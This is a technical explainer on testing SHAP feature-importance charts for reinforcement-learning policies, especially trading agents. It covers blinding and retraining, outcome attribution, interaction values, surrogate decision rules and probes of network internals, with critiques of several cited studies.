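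Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. They take these examples as proof that SHAP scores can mislead. They propose keeping Shapley's formula but giving each coalition of features a value derived from this logical definition instead of the average output.

The calculations are correct, and they show that a SHAP value of zero for a single trade does not necessarily mean the policy ignored that feature. Whether the zero is a flaw in SHAP is more debatable, because the feature's two effects on the average output do cancel. Finding which features would have been enough to guarantee the trade requires a different method.

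The examples are also less of a problem for a global chart. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all four inputs gives 0.25 for x and 0.5 for y, so x no longer looks irrelevant. The theorem from Bhattacharjee and colleagues implies that x gets a nonzero bar here, because the output depends on x and every combination of values occurs in the data.

### Whether important features earn the return

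A policy with a margin of 3b has the same SHAP importance chart whether b predicts prices perfectly or not at all. To connect importance with performance, the analyst has to change what the policy observes and let it trade.

Engelhardt and colleagues calculated each feature's importance in the six control tasks they used to study background data, using 1,000 observations and 1,000 background rows. They then blinded the trained agent to each feature in turn by fixing that feature at its average value, and ran the agent for 100 episodes each time. The table shows how a feature's importance correlates with the agent's return when it is blinded to that feature. A strong negative correlation means that the agent's return falls most when it is blinded to important features.

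| Task | Features | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

Importance is clearly related to return in five of the six tasks, but not closely enough to replace a direct test. In the half-cheetah task, it explains little more than a quarter of the variation in return. The strong correlations also come from very few points. The lunar lander has only eight features, so a rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.97 to −0.30.

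Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the exception. Its performance collapses by almost the same amount whichever feature is hidden, so every feature is essential even though the SHAP bars differ in length. In the other tasks too, hiding some features with short bars caused large losses. Videos of these episodes showed the robot falling over or reaching a state that ended the episode early. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP may handle interactions between features badly, and that the resulting errors matter most where a small mistake is irreversible.

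Inventory could play a similar role in trading. Its bar may be short because the policy always keeps its position small. Suppose the agent trades 100 shares every minute, and its other signals lead it to buy or sell at random with equal probability. Without inventory as an input, its position follows a random walk, and after 390 trades it typically holds or owes about 2,000 shares. SHAP explains one decision at a time, so it doesn't measure this build-up.

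Average returns can hide another kind of failure, inconsistent performance. When the swimmer couldn't observe the angle of its front tip, it did very well in some episodes and stopped moving in others. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it didn't indicate which side the tip was on. A trading policy with a feature hidden might earn 200 dollars on half of all days and lose 100 on the other half. Its average is the same as that of a policy that earns 50 dollars every day, but it is much riskier.

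The replacement value also matters. Replacing a signal that is always −1 or +1 with its average, 0, gives the network a value it has never received. Fixing the spread while the bid and ask keep moving creates the same impossible order books as marginal replacement. Some of the fall in return may come from the network's response to these unfamiliar inputs. It is safer to replace linked features together, using values recorded on another day, and to check whether the result changes with the day chosen.

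### Blinding and retraining answer different questions

Engelhardt and colleagues wanted to know whether every feature was essential to the hopper task or only to the agent they had trained. They trained new agents, each with one feature set to zero throughout training and testing. None of the new agents matched the original agent's average return of about 3,660, but for eight of the 11 features the return was about 3,000 or more. The original agent needed those eight features because it had learned to rely on them, and other agents could learn to walk fairly well without any one of them.

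A trading example shows how far the two tests can differ. Suppose b predicts the next price move perfectly, and t agrees with b 90 per cent of the time. The policy follows b, ignores t, and picks a side at random when b is hidden. Each trade earns 1 if it is on the correct side and loses 1 otherwise.

| Feature removed | Average profit of the blinded policy | Average profit after retraining |
|---|---|---|
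| None | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.8 |
| t | 1 | 1 |
| b and t | 0 | 0 |

Blinding shows that the current policy depends entirely on b, but retraining shows that b is worth only 0.2 per trade to an agent that can use t. A trader who fears that the feed for b will fail tomorrow should look at the blinding result, because the policy won't have time to adapt. The retraining result is more relevant to deciding whether to renew the subscription to that feed.

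An importance chart describes the trained policy, so blinding that policy tests the chart more directly than retraining does. Engelhardt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the hopper's original importance values and the returns of the retrained agents. They point out that there was no reason to expect a relationship, since the retrained agents are different policies.

Neither test justifies removing several features if the analyst has tested them only one at a time. In the control tasks, performance often collapsed completely when several features were hidden together, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm. The paper gives no figures for this, but redundancy between features can explain it. Suppose a trading policy adds up three momentum signals that always agree, and buys or sells according to the sign of the total. Fixing any one signal at zero leaves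 the decision unchanged, but fixing all three at zero leaves the policy with no signal.

### Attributing the return itself

Blinding changes a feature at every decision, so it doesn't show which decisions needed the information. Beechey and colleagues address this with outcome attribution, which uses Shapley's formula to divide the expected return from one state among the features. The value of a coalition C is the return the agent would expect if it saw only the features in C whenever it was in that state, and every feature in all other states. When it sees only C, the agent uses the average action probabilities from conditional replacement.

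The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on reaching its destination. At the first road sign, direction and distance affect which way the car turns but not its return, because both routes are the same length.

At the second sign, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. If the car can read the direction or the distance, it turns the correct way and its return is 9. If it can read neither, it guesses, and the average return is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Direction and distance therefore contribute 2.5 each to the return. Their contributions to the chosen action are 0.25 each at both signs, so a chart of behaviour doesn't show that a wrong turn is harmless at the first sign but lowers the return at the second.

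The method also works in the noughts-and-crosses position where every square got zero credit for the predicted return. Outcome attribution gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line.

An outcome attribution could show that inventory strongly affected two of a trading policy's orders but changed the expected profit from only one. The attribution could also be negative, if the policy's response to a feature loses money. Under conditional replacement, a feature's contributions to behaviour must average zero over the states the policy visits, but its contributions to return don't have to. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether the average contribution to return is a useful summary.

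The main obstacle is computation. Their largest example is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as close to the limit for exact Shapley values. Even there, they had to estimate the returns by simulation. For a trading policy with 10 features, running 100 continuations per coalition would mean simulating about 100,000 partial trading days to explain one order.

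Measuring how a single order affects profit may take millions of simulations. Suppose daily profit has a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars and the order changes its expected value by 50 cents. The analyst would need four million independent simulations to reduce the standard error of one average to 50 cents. Reusing the same random events for every coalition would help, but the analyst would still need a simulator, because historical data can't show how the market would have responded to a different order.

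Outcome attribution also differs from blinding. With continuous prices and volumes, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so outcome attribution measures the effect of missing information at a single decision. It would miss most of the damage done by hiding the agent's inventory from it all day.

### Removing feature groups from an execution agent

Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, measured the value of information by retraining their agent. The agent has to sell 20 or 60 lots (units of the asset) within 150 seconds. Every 15 seconds it decides how much to sell immediately, how much to offer at each of several higher prices, and how much to hold back. When time runs out, it must sell whatever is left at the available price. In the simplest market they simulate, traders exchange about 95 lots in 150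 seconds, so 60 lots is a very large order.

They trained one version with all the features and three versions that each lacked one group:

- the volumes at the first five price levels on each side of the book
- recent flow, which covers the balance of buying and selling in new orders and cancellations, and the latest change in the mid-price
- the price levels and queue positions of the agent's own orders.

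The table gives the average revenue per lot compared with selling at the initial best bid, in ticks (the smallest possible price change). The first market contains only traders who act at random. The second adds traders who react to order-book imbalance, and the third also has a trader who steadily buys or steadily sells.

| Market | Lots | All features | No volumes | No recent flow | No own-order positions |
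|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders | 20 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Random traders | 60 | −0.72 | −0.73 | −0.79 | −0.77 |
| With imbalance traders | 20 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| With imbalance traders | 60 | −0.25 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| With a steady trader too | 20 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| With a steady trader too | 60 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Removing the volumes gave the worst result in four of the six cases. The exceptions are the 60-lot sales in two markets, one with only random traders and one with a steady trader. The paper's text gives the wrong market for one of these exceptions. The evidence that volumes matter is strongest in the 20-lot sales, where removing them cost 0.23, 0.23 and 0.44 ticks per lot.

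The value of recent flow depends much more on the market. Removing recent flow made no difference to the 20-lot sale among random traders, where past orders do little to predict which way the price will drift. In the 60-lot sale with a steady trader, removing it cost 0.23 ticks per lot and eliminated the agent's whole gain over the initial bid. A single ranking would not show this dependence on the market and order size.

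Each figure is an average over 10,000 simulated sales, so the standard error of the difference between two agents is only about 0.01 ticks in the first two markets and 0.03 in the third. But the table has one result for each combination, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the agent's results depend heavily on training. When Cheridito and Weiss trained the full agent with 320 simulated sales per update instead of 1,280, its result for 60 lots in the third market fell from 0.23 to −0.01. That drop is as large as the effect of removing recent flow, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence about the features.

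There is another reason to be cautious about treating the agent's own orders as unimportant. The agent also receives the share of its remaining stock that it has on offer at each price, and the paper doesn't list this among the removed features. If it stayed in, the agent still had information about roughly where its orders were and had lost mainly their places in the queue.

Cheridito and Weiss didn't calculate SHAP values, so their study can't show whether an importance chart would have predicted these losses. It does show that a test of that prediction should measure the money lost when the information is missing.

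### A test sequence for a trading policy

The cheapest tests should come first, because they reduce the number of policies to retrain.

1. Choose the measures before looking at the chart. Profit should include the spread, fees and the effect of the agent's own orders on the price. Any stock left at the close should count at the price the agent could actually get for it, not at the mid-price. The analyst should also record the largest position and the average result on the worst 1 per cent of days.
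2. Calculate the ordinary and shuffled importance charts. Features with short bars in both are candidates for removal. Features with long bars in either need a test of whether they help or hurt.
3. Blind the policy to each feature in turn, keeping linked features together. Every version should trade on the same simulated days with the same random seeds, so that the analyst can compare results day by day.
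4. Blind the policy to all the candidates for removal at once, in case some of them substitute for others.
5. Repeat the blinding tests in rare conditions, such as a price crash, a nearly empty order book or a delayed data feed. If crashes occur on one day in 200, a random sample of 500 days has an 8 per cent chance of containing none, so the analyst should simulate extra crashes and report them separately.
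6. Retrain without the features that still look unnecessary, using several seeds, and compare the new policies with several retrained on all the features. The retrained policies then need the same tests in rare conditions.

The following results are invented and are given in dollars per day. Momentum has the longest bar in the importance chart, and inventory has one of the shortest.

| Blinded feature | Profit before costs | Costs | Profit after costs | Average on the worst 1% of days |
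|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 60 | −300 |
| Momentum | 85 | 15 | 70 | −280 |
| Inventory | 88 | 40 | 48 | −1,500 |

Hiding momentum from the policy lowers its profit before costs by 15 dollars but saves 25 dollars in costs. The policy therefore loses 10 dollars by using the most important feature in the chart, because momentum triggers trades that cost more than they earn. Before removing momentum, the analyst should check whether a policy retrained with the full trading costs in its reward uses it more selectively.

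Hiding inventory from the policy lowers its average daily profit by 12 dollars. The whole drop comes from the worst 1 per cent of days, when the policy loses an extra 1,200 dollars a day. A test on ordinary days alone would have found no drop in profit, which would have supported removing the feature that limits losses in a crash.

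## Recovering the decision rule behind the ranking

A feature importance chart names a policy's inputs without stating the rule that connects them. People who want more than a ranking often ask for the policy's "reasoning", which can mean three things:

- Input-output dependence, meaning how the order side changes when an input changes.
- A compact rule, such as "buy when the queue signal and the inventory have the same sign", that correctly predicts decisions the analyst hasn't looked at yet.
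- Internal computation, meaning the steps by which the network's layers turn an observation into logits.

A claim that the policy's decisions depend on an input is right if changing that input has the stated effect. A proposed decision rule is right if it predicts new decisions. A claim about the policy's internal computation needs evidence from inside the network.

### Features that act together

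The policies with margins of b + q + t and 2bq + t had identical bars, although b (the queue signal) and q (the sign of the inventory) act together only in the second. The Shapley interaction value measures this for a pair of features i and j:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |C|! × (|F| − |C| − 2)! / (|F| − 1)! ] × [ v(C with i and j) − v(C with i) − v(C with j) + v(C) ]

The sum runs over every coalition C that contains neither feature. The first bracket is the weight on each coalition, and the weights sum to 1. The second bracket is the effect of adding both features to C, minus the effects of adding each one alone.

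For b and q in the margin 2bq + t, the coalition C is either empty or contains only t, with a weight of ½ each. With the three signs independent, as before, the brackets are:

- With C empty, 2bq − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2bq.
- With t in C, (2bq + t) − t − t + t = 2bq.

The interaction value is therefore 2bq, with an average size of 2. The value is 0 for the other two pairs and for every pair in the policy with a margin of b + q + t. Interaction values also distinguish the margins 2bq + 2tm and 2bt + 2qm, whose scatter plots were identical. Some software splits each interaction equally between the two features, so a reader may see bq twice instead of 2bq once.

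Average pairwise interactions still don't identify the decision rule. A policy with margin bqt and one with margin (bq + bt + qt)/2 both have an average interaction of ½ for every pair of signals. The first buys when an even number of the signals are negative, and the second buys when all three agree, so they make opposite decisions in half of all cases.

The replacement rule also affects interactions. The earlier trader with a margin of 3b ignored the trade signal t, which agreed with b 90 per cent of the time. Under conditional replacement, the interaction of b and t is 3b − 3b − 2.4t + 0 = −2.4t, even though the network never combines them. Under marginal replacement, the interaction is 0.

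### Direction and fit beside each bar

Kim and colleagues propose a φ-table, which adds columns to the usual importance ranking. The analyst takes the features with the highest global importance and fits a linear model that predicts the black-box model's output from them. The table lists each feature's coefficient, whose sign shows whether the predicted output rises or falls as the feature increases, along with a confidence interval. It also reports how much of the output's variation the linear model explains and how much the coefficients change when the analyst refits the linear model on resampled rows.

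With all variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the policy b + q + t gets three coefficients of 0.58, and the linear model explains all the variation. The policy 2bq + t gets coefficients of 0, 0 and 0.45, and the linear model explains only 20 per cent. A reader would see that b and q matter but have no overall direction, and that a linear summary misses most of the policy, but the table doesn't show what the summary misses.

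Good fit and stable coefficients don't always go together. On California house prices, the linear model explained 78 per cent of the variation in the black-box output, but resampling moved the coefficients by an average of 65 per cent of their overall size. On bike rentals it explained only 40 per cent, and the coefficients moved by 13 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested regression models, not trading policies. A version of their test for a trading policy should use the margin as the output and resample whole days.

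### Averages over parts of the input space

Splitting the chart by action or volatility requires the analyst to choose the groups. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, instead find groups of cases in which the same features matter, and average within each group. Applied to a trading policy, their method would work like this:

1. For each feature, train a model to predict the margin from all the other features.
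2. At each recorded decision, calculate how much the squared prediction error rises without that feature.
3. Group decisions that have similar increases across all features.
4. Average the increases within each group, and assign each new decision to the group whose observations are closest to it.

These averages measure prediction error, so they are not SHAP values. In the simplest test, the output was the sum of two features when a switch variable was negative and the sum of two others when it was positive. The method correctly identified the features in use 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single global average and 41 per cent for Shapley values.

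The 41 per cent is surprisingly low. When the switch is negative, a feature's exact Shapley value is three quarters of its value if it is active and one quarter if it is inactive. If the ranking leaves out the switch, as the paper describes, ranking by exact values should identify the active features about 80 per cent of the time. SHAP does give inactive features some credit, but the size of the gap may partly reflect how the researchers estimated or ranked the values.

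Amoukou and Brunel also show that their own method fails when the output equals one feature times the sign of another. The term 2bq has this form. Leaving b or q out of 2bq + t raises the squared error by 4 at every decision, and leaving out t raises it by 1, so all the decisions look alike and fall into one group. They suggest adding the signed change in the prediction, which would separate the decisions where b and q agree from those where they differ.

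### Changing a feature until the side flips

A more direct way to study dependence is to change a recorded market state and run the policy again.

1. Pick a recorded decision and one feature, such as the volume at the best bid.
2. Choose the range of values to try from recorded moments with a similar price, spread and time of day.
3. At each value, update every input that depends on it, such as the imbalance.
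4. Run the network and record all three logits, not a sampled action.
5. Note the smallest change that makes the sell logit overtake the buy logit, or the reverse. Note separately when holding becomes the most probable action.
6. Repeat this for many decisions on different days, and count the decisions that never flip within the range.

Suppose the margin is four times the imbalance minus 1, with 300 shares at the bid and 100 at the ask. The imbalance is 0.5 and the margin is 1, so the policy prefers buying. The decision flips when the margin reaches zero, at an imbalance of 0.25. If the ask volume stays the same, this happens when the bid volume falls to about 167 shares. The flip could happen in the market if similar moments had between 150 and 600 shares at the bid, but the analyst should record no flip if they never had fewer than 200.

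Flip tests can contradict the ranking. In the policy 2bq + t, all three features have SHAP bars of length 1, but reversing b or q flips the side at every decision and reversing t never does. This is because t is always ±1 and can't outweigh 2bq, which is always ±2. In the policy b + q + t, reversing any one signal flips the side in half of all decisions, those where the other two signals disagree.

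Changing one feature at a time misses cases where two features have to change together to alter the decision. For example, if a policy buys when either of two signals is positive, and both are positive, reversing one signal doesn't change the decision. The analyst can repeat the test on pairs with large interaction values. Unlike blinding, a flip test covers single decisions and doesn't measure the effect on profit.

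### Jumps in SHAP values over time

Analysts who plot SHAP values minute by minute sometimes misread a jump as a change in how much the policy relies on a feature. Engelhardt and colleagues warn against this with an example from their simulated swimmer. The SHAP value of the tip's sideways speed, for one of the two rotors, changes sharply around steps 10 and 25. The rotor's action jumps at the same time, so these changes don't necessarily mean that the feature's importance changed.

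SHAP values must sum to the output minus its average, so when the output jumps, at least one of them must change. The largest contributor's SHAP value will usually jump too. In the swimmer, the contribution from the tip's speed is large and always has the same sign as the action.

The same thing happens with a trading margin of 3b. When the longer queue switches from the bid to the ask, b's SHAP value drops from +3 to −3, but b is equally important before and after, and the rule hasn't changed. A policy that no longer learns follows the same rule all day, however much its SHAP values move.

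A jump in a feature's SHAP value is more informative when the feature's own value has not changed. In the policy 2bq + t, suppose b remains +1 while the trader's inventory goes from positive to negative. The SHAP value of b then falls from +1 to −1, which shows that its effect depends on another input. An analyst should therefore plot the output, the feature's value and its SHAP value together.

### Fitting a readable rule to the policy

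SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao proposed in 2025, uses Shapley values to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the policy. Qian and Zhao (2026) describe the procedure, and extend it, in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. The original takes a trained policy with two actions and a set of recorded states:

1. Calculate the SHAP values of all features at each state.
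2. Sort these lists of SHAP values into two clusters, one for each action.
3. Find a boundary point, a recorded state whose list is about equally far from both cluster centres.
4. Fit a linear regression to boundary points, to describe where the policy switches actions.

Li and colleagues used simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The method assumes that states with similar SHAP values lead to the same action. With two actions, this is reasonable if SHAP explains the margin, because the SHAP values then add up to the margin minus its average. But the policy may not switch actions at the midpoint between two clusters. Suppose a policy has one feature and an average margin of 0, and its SHAP values centre on +6 for buys and −2 for sells. The midpoint is +2, but the policy buys at any value above 0.

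With more than two actions, the nearest clusters do not reliably identify the action, so Qian and Zhao run the policy at each boundary point to see which action it chooses. They applied this to two Atari games, using 1,000 recorded episodes per agent and 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. They found one boundary point for each pair of actions, which gives 36 points for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. A policy that buys, sells or holds would have only three points, far too few to recover a trading rule.

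Qian and Zhao measure fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. A logistic regression that imitated a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but performed poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree that imitated a deep Q-learning agent scored higher than the agent, despite a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent.

*ReShap* drops the boundary points and fits the surrogate to every recorded pair of state and action. It still calculates SHAP values, but only to describe which features matter, not to find the rule. The tests cover the same two games and a lunar lander, again with 1,000 episodes each. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

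| Task | Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Deep Q-learning | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | Deep Q-learning | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander | Deep Q-learning | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

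A third kind of agent, trained with A2C, repeated a single action in both games, so any surrogate could copy it perfectly. Linear regression does badly because it predicts an action's code number, which has the same problem as averaging the codes for buy, sell and hold.

For the deep Q-learning lander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78 per cent of states and the logistic regression in 73 per cent, but the logistic regression earned more than four times as much as the tree. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent, but an explanation should put fidelity first, because a surrogate that earns twice as much as the agent is following a different rule. Return is still a useful check on whether the surrogate and the agent disagree at critical moments.

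The trees are also harder to read than the published diagrams suggest, because the diagrams show only three levels of questions and the results come from the full trees. In the Atari games, the questions are about numbered features with no stated meaning. The lander's inputs are more like a trading policy's, since all eight are named quantities such as height and speed. None of the tasks has an order book, trading costs or other traders who react to the agent.

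A trading surrogate's fidelity also needs a baseline. If the policy holds 90 per cent of the time, a rule that always holds has a fidelity of 90 per cent. A tree with 92 per cent fidelity could match every hold but only one in five trades. The analyst should fit the surrogate on some days, score it on others, and report fidelity separately for buys, sells and holds.

### Rules and narratives for stock-trading agents

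*Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (Portelli, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Malta, combines several of these methods. It covers four agents that trade the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index once a day. Each agent used a different algorithm (PPO, A2C, DDPG or TD3), and the last two are designed for continuous actions. The test period ran from July 2020 to June 2021.

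Portelli calculated SHAP values and three gradient-based attributions, then compared them across rising, falling and sideways markets. Bollinger bands, which mark a range around a stock's recent average price, were prominent for all four agents, but the individual features were much less stable. Between rising and sideways markets, the four lists of top five features had only one entry in common. That could reflect real changes in which features matter, but with similar indicators for 30 stocks, small differences can easily reorder the lists.

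To check the SHAP rankings, Portelli trained a separate model to predict each agent's direction and then hid features from it. For PPO, average accuracy was 0.43 with the top-ranked features hidden, 0.50 with random ones hidden and 0.54 with the lowest-ranked hidden, which is the order a good ranking should produce. For DDPG and TD3, hiding the top-ranked features reduced accuracy less than hiding random ones.

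The next step was to fit a small decision tree to each agent.

| Agent | Fidelity of the tree | Share of the most common action |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| PPO | 0.562 | 0.355 |
| DDPG | 0.582 | 0.347 |
| TD3 | 0.570 | 0.454 |

The trees beat the baseline of always choosing the most common action, but they still get more than four decisions in ten wrong. They also predict a very simplified version of each agent's decision. Each agent outputs a number from −1 to 1 for every stock, and Portelli averages the 30 numbers and rounds the result to sell, hold or buy. An agent that buys 15 stocks and sells the other 15 in equal amounts therefore counts as holding.

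These figures probably don't measure how well the trees predict new decisions. The mix of actions is identical in the fitting and evaluation data, so Portelli probably scored the trees on the same days used to fit them. The A2C results are also inconsistent. Portelli reports an overall fidelity of 0.486, but 0.684 for rising markets and 0.517 for sideways ones, which together cover 240 of the 251 days.

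Portelli then had three language models turn the attributions, tree rules and market conditions into written explanations of 144 decisions. The prompts allowed the models to mention only the features listed for each decision. Between 0.8 and 43.5 per cent of feature mentions broke this restriction, depending on the model, the prompt and the intended reader. This measure doesn't detect wrong signs, wrong numbers or unsupported causal claims. Even a faithful explanation could be no more accurate than the attributions and tree rules it was based on.

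Twelve novices with some background in finance rated the charts and narratives on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the explanations 4.08 for clarity and 3.75 for trust, but when asked whether they would trust individual explanations in real trading, they gave an average of only 3.13. Eleven of the 12 wanted a trading assistant to provide both charts and text, although eight found the decision tree easier to understand as a diagram alone.

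These answers are useful for designing an assistant, but the survey measured participants' opinions, not whether they could predict the agent's next trade. Participants always saw the chart before the text, so the order may have influenced their preferences.

### Inside the network

Interaction values, the φ-table, regional averages and flip tests all describe how the network's output depends on its inputs. SILVER and *ReShap* are meant to produce a compact rule, but they do so only if the surrogate is short and predicts new decisions. Portelli's study describes input-output dependence and also attempts to recover a rule, and its narratives restate both in words. None of these methods establishes how the network computes its output, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

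For example, if b and q are always +1 or −1, one network could calculate 2bq as |b + q| − |b − q|, and another as 2 − 2|b − q|. Both give 2 when the signs match and −2 when they differ, so the two networks have the same SHAP values, interactions, flips and surrogates.

To tell the two networks apart, the analyst has to change a value inside them. Suppose both networks have a hidden unit that holds |b − q|. When b and q are both +1, this unit is 0 and the result is 2. Overwriting the unit with 2, its value when the signs differ, changes the result to 0 in the first network and −2 in the second.

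The difference would matter if someone later fed the policy the size of the inventory instead of its sign. With b = 1 and q = 3, the first network's result is 2, which favours buying, and the second's is −2, which favours selling.
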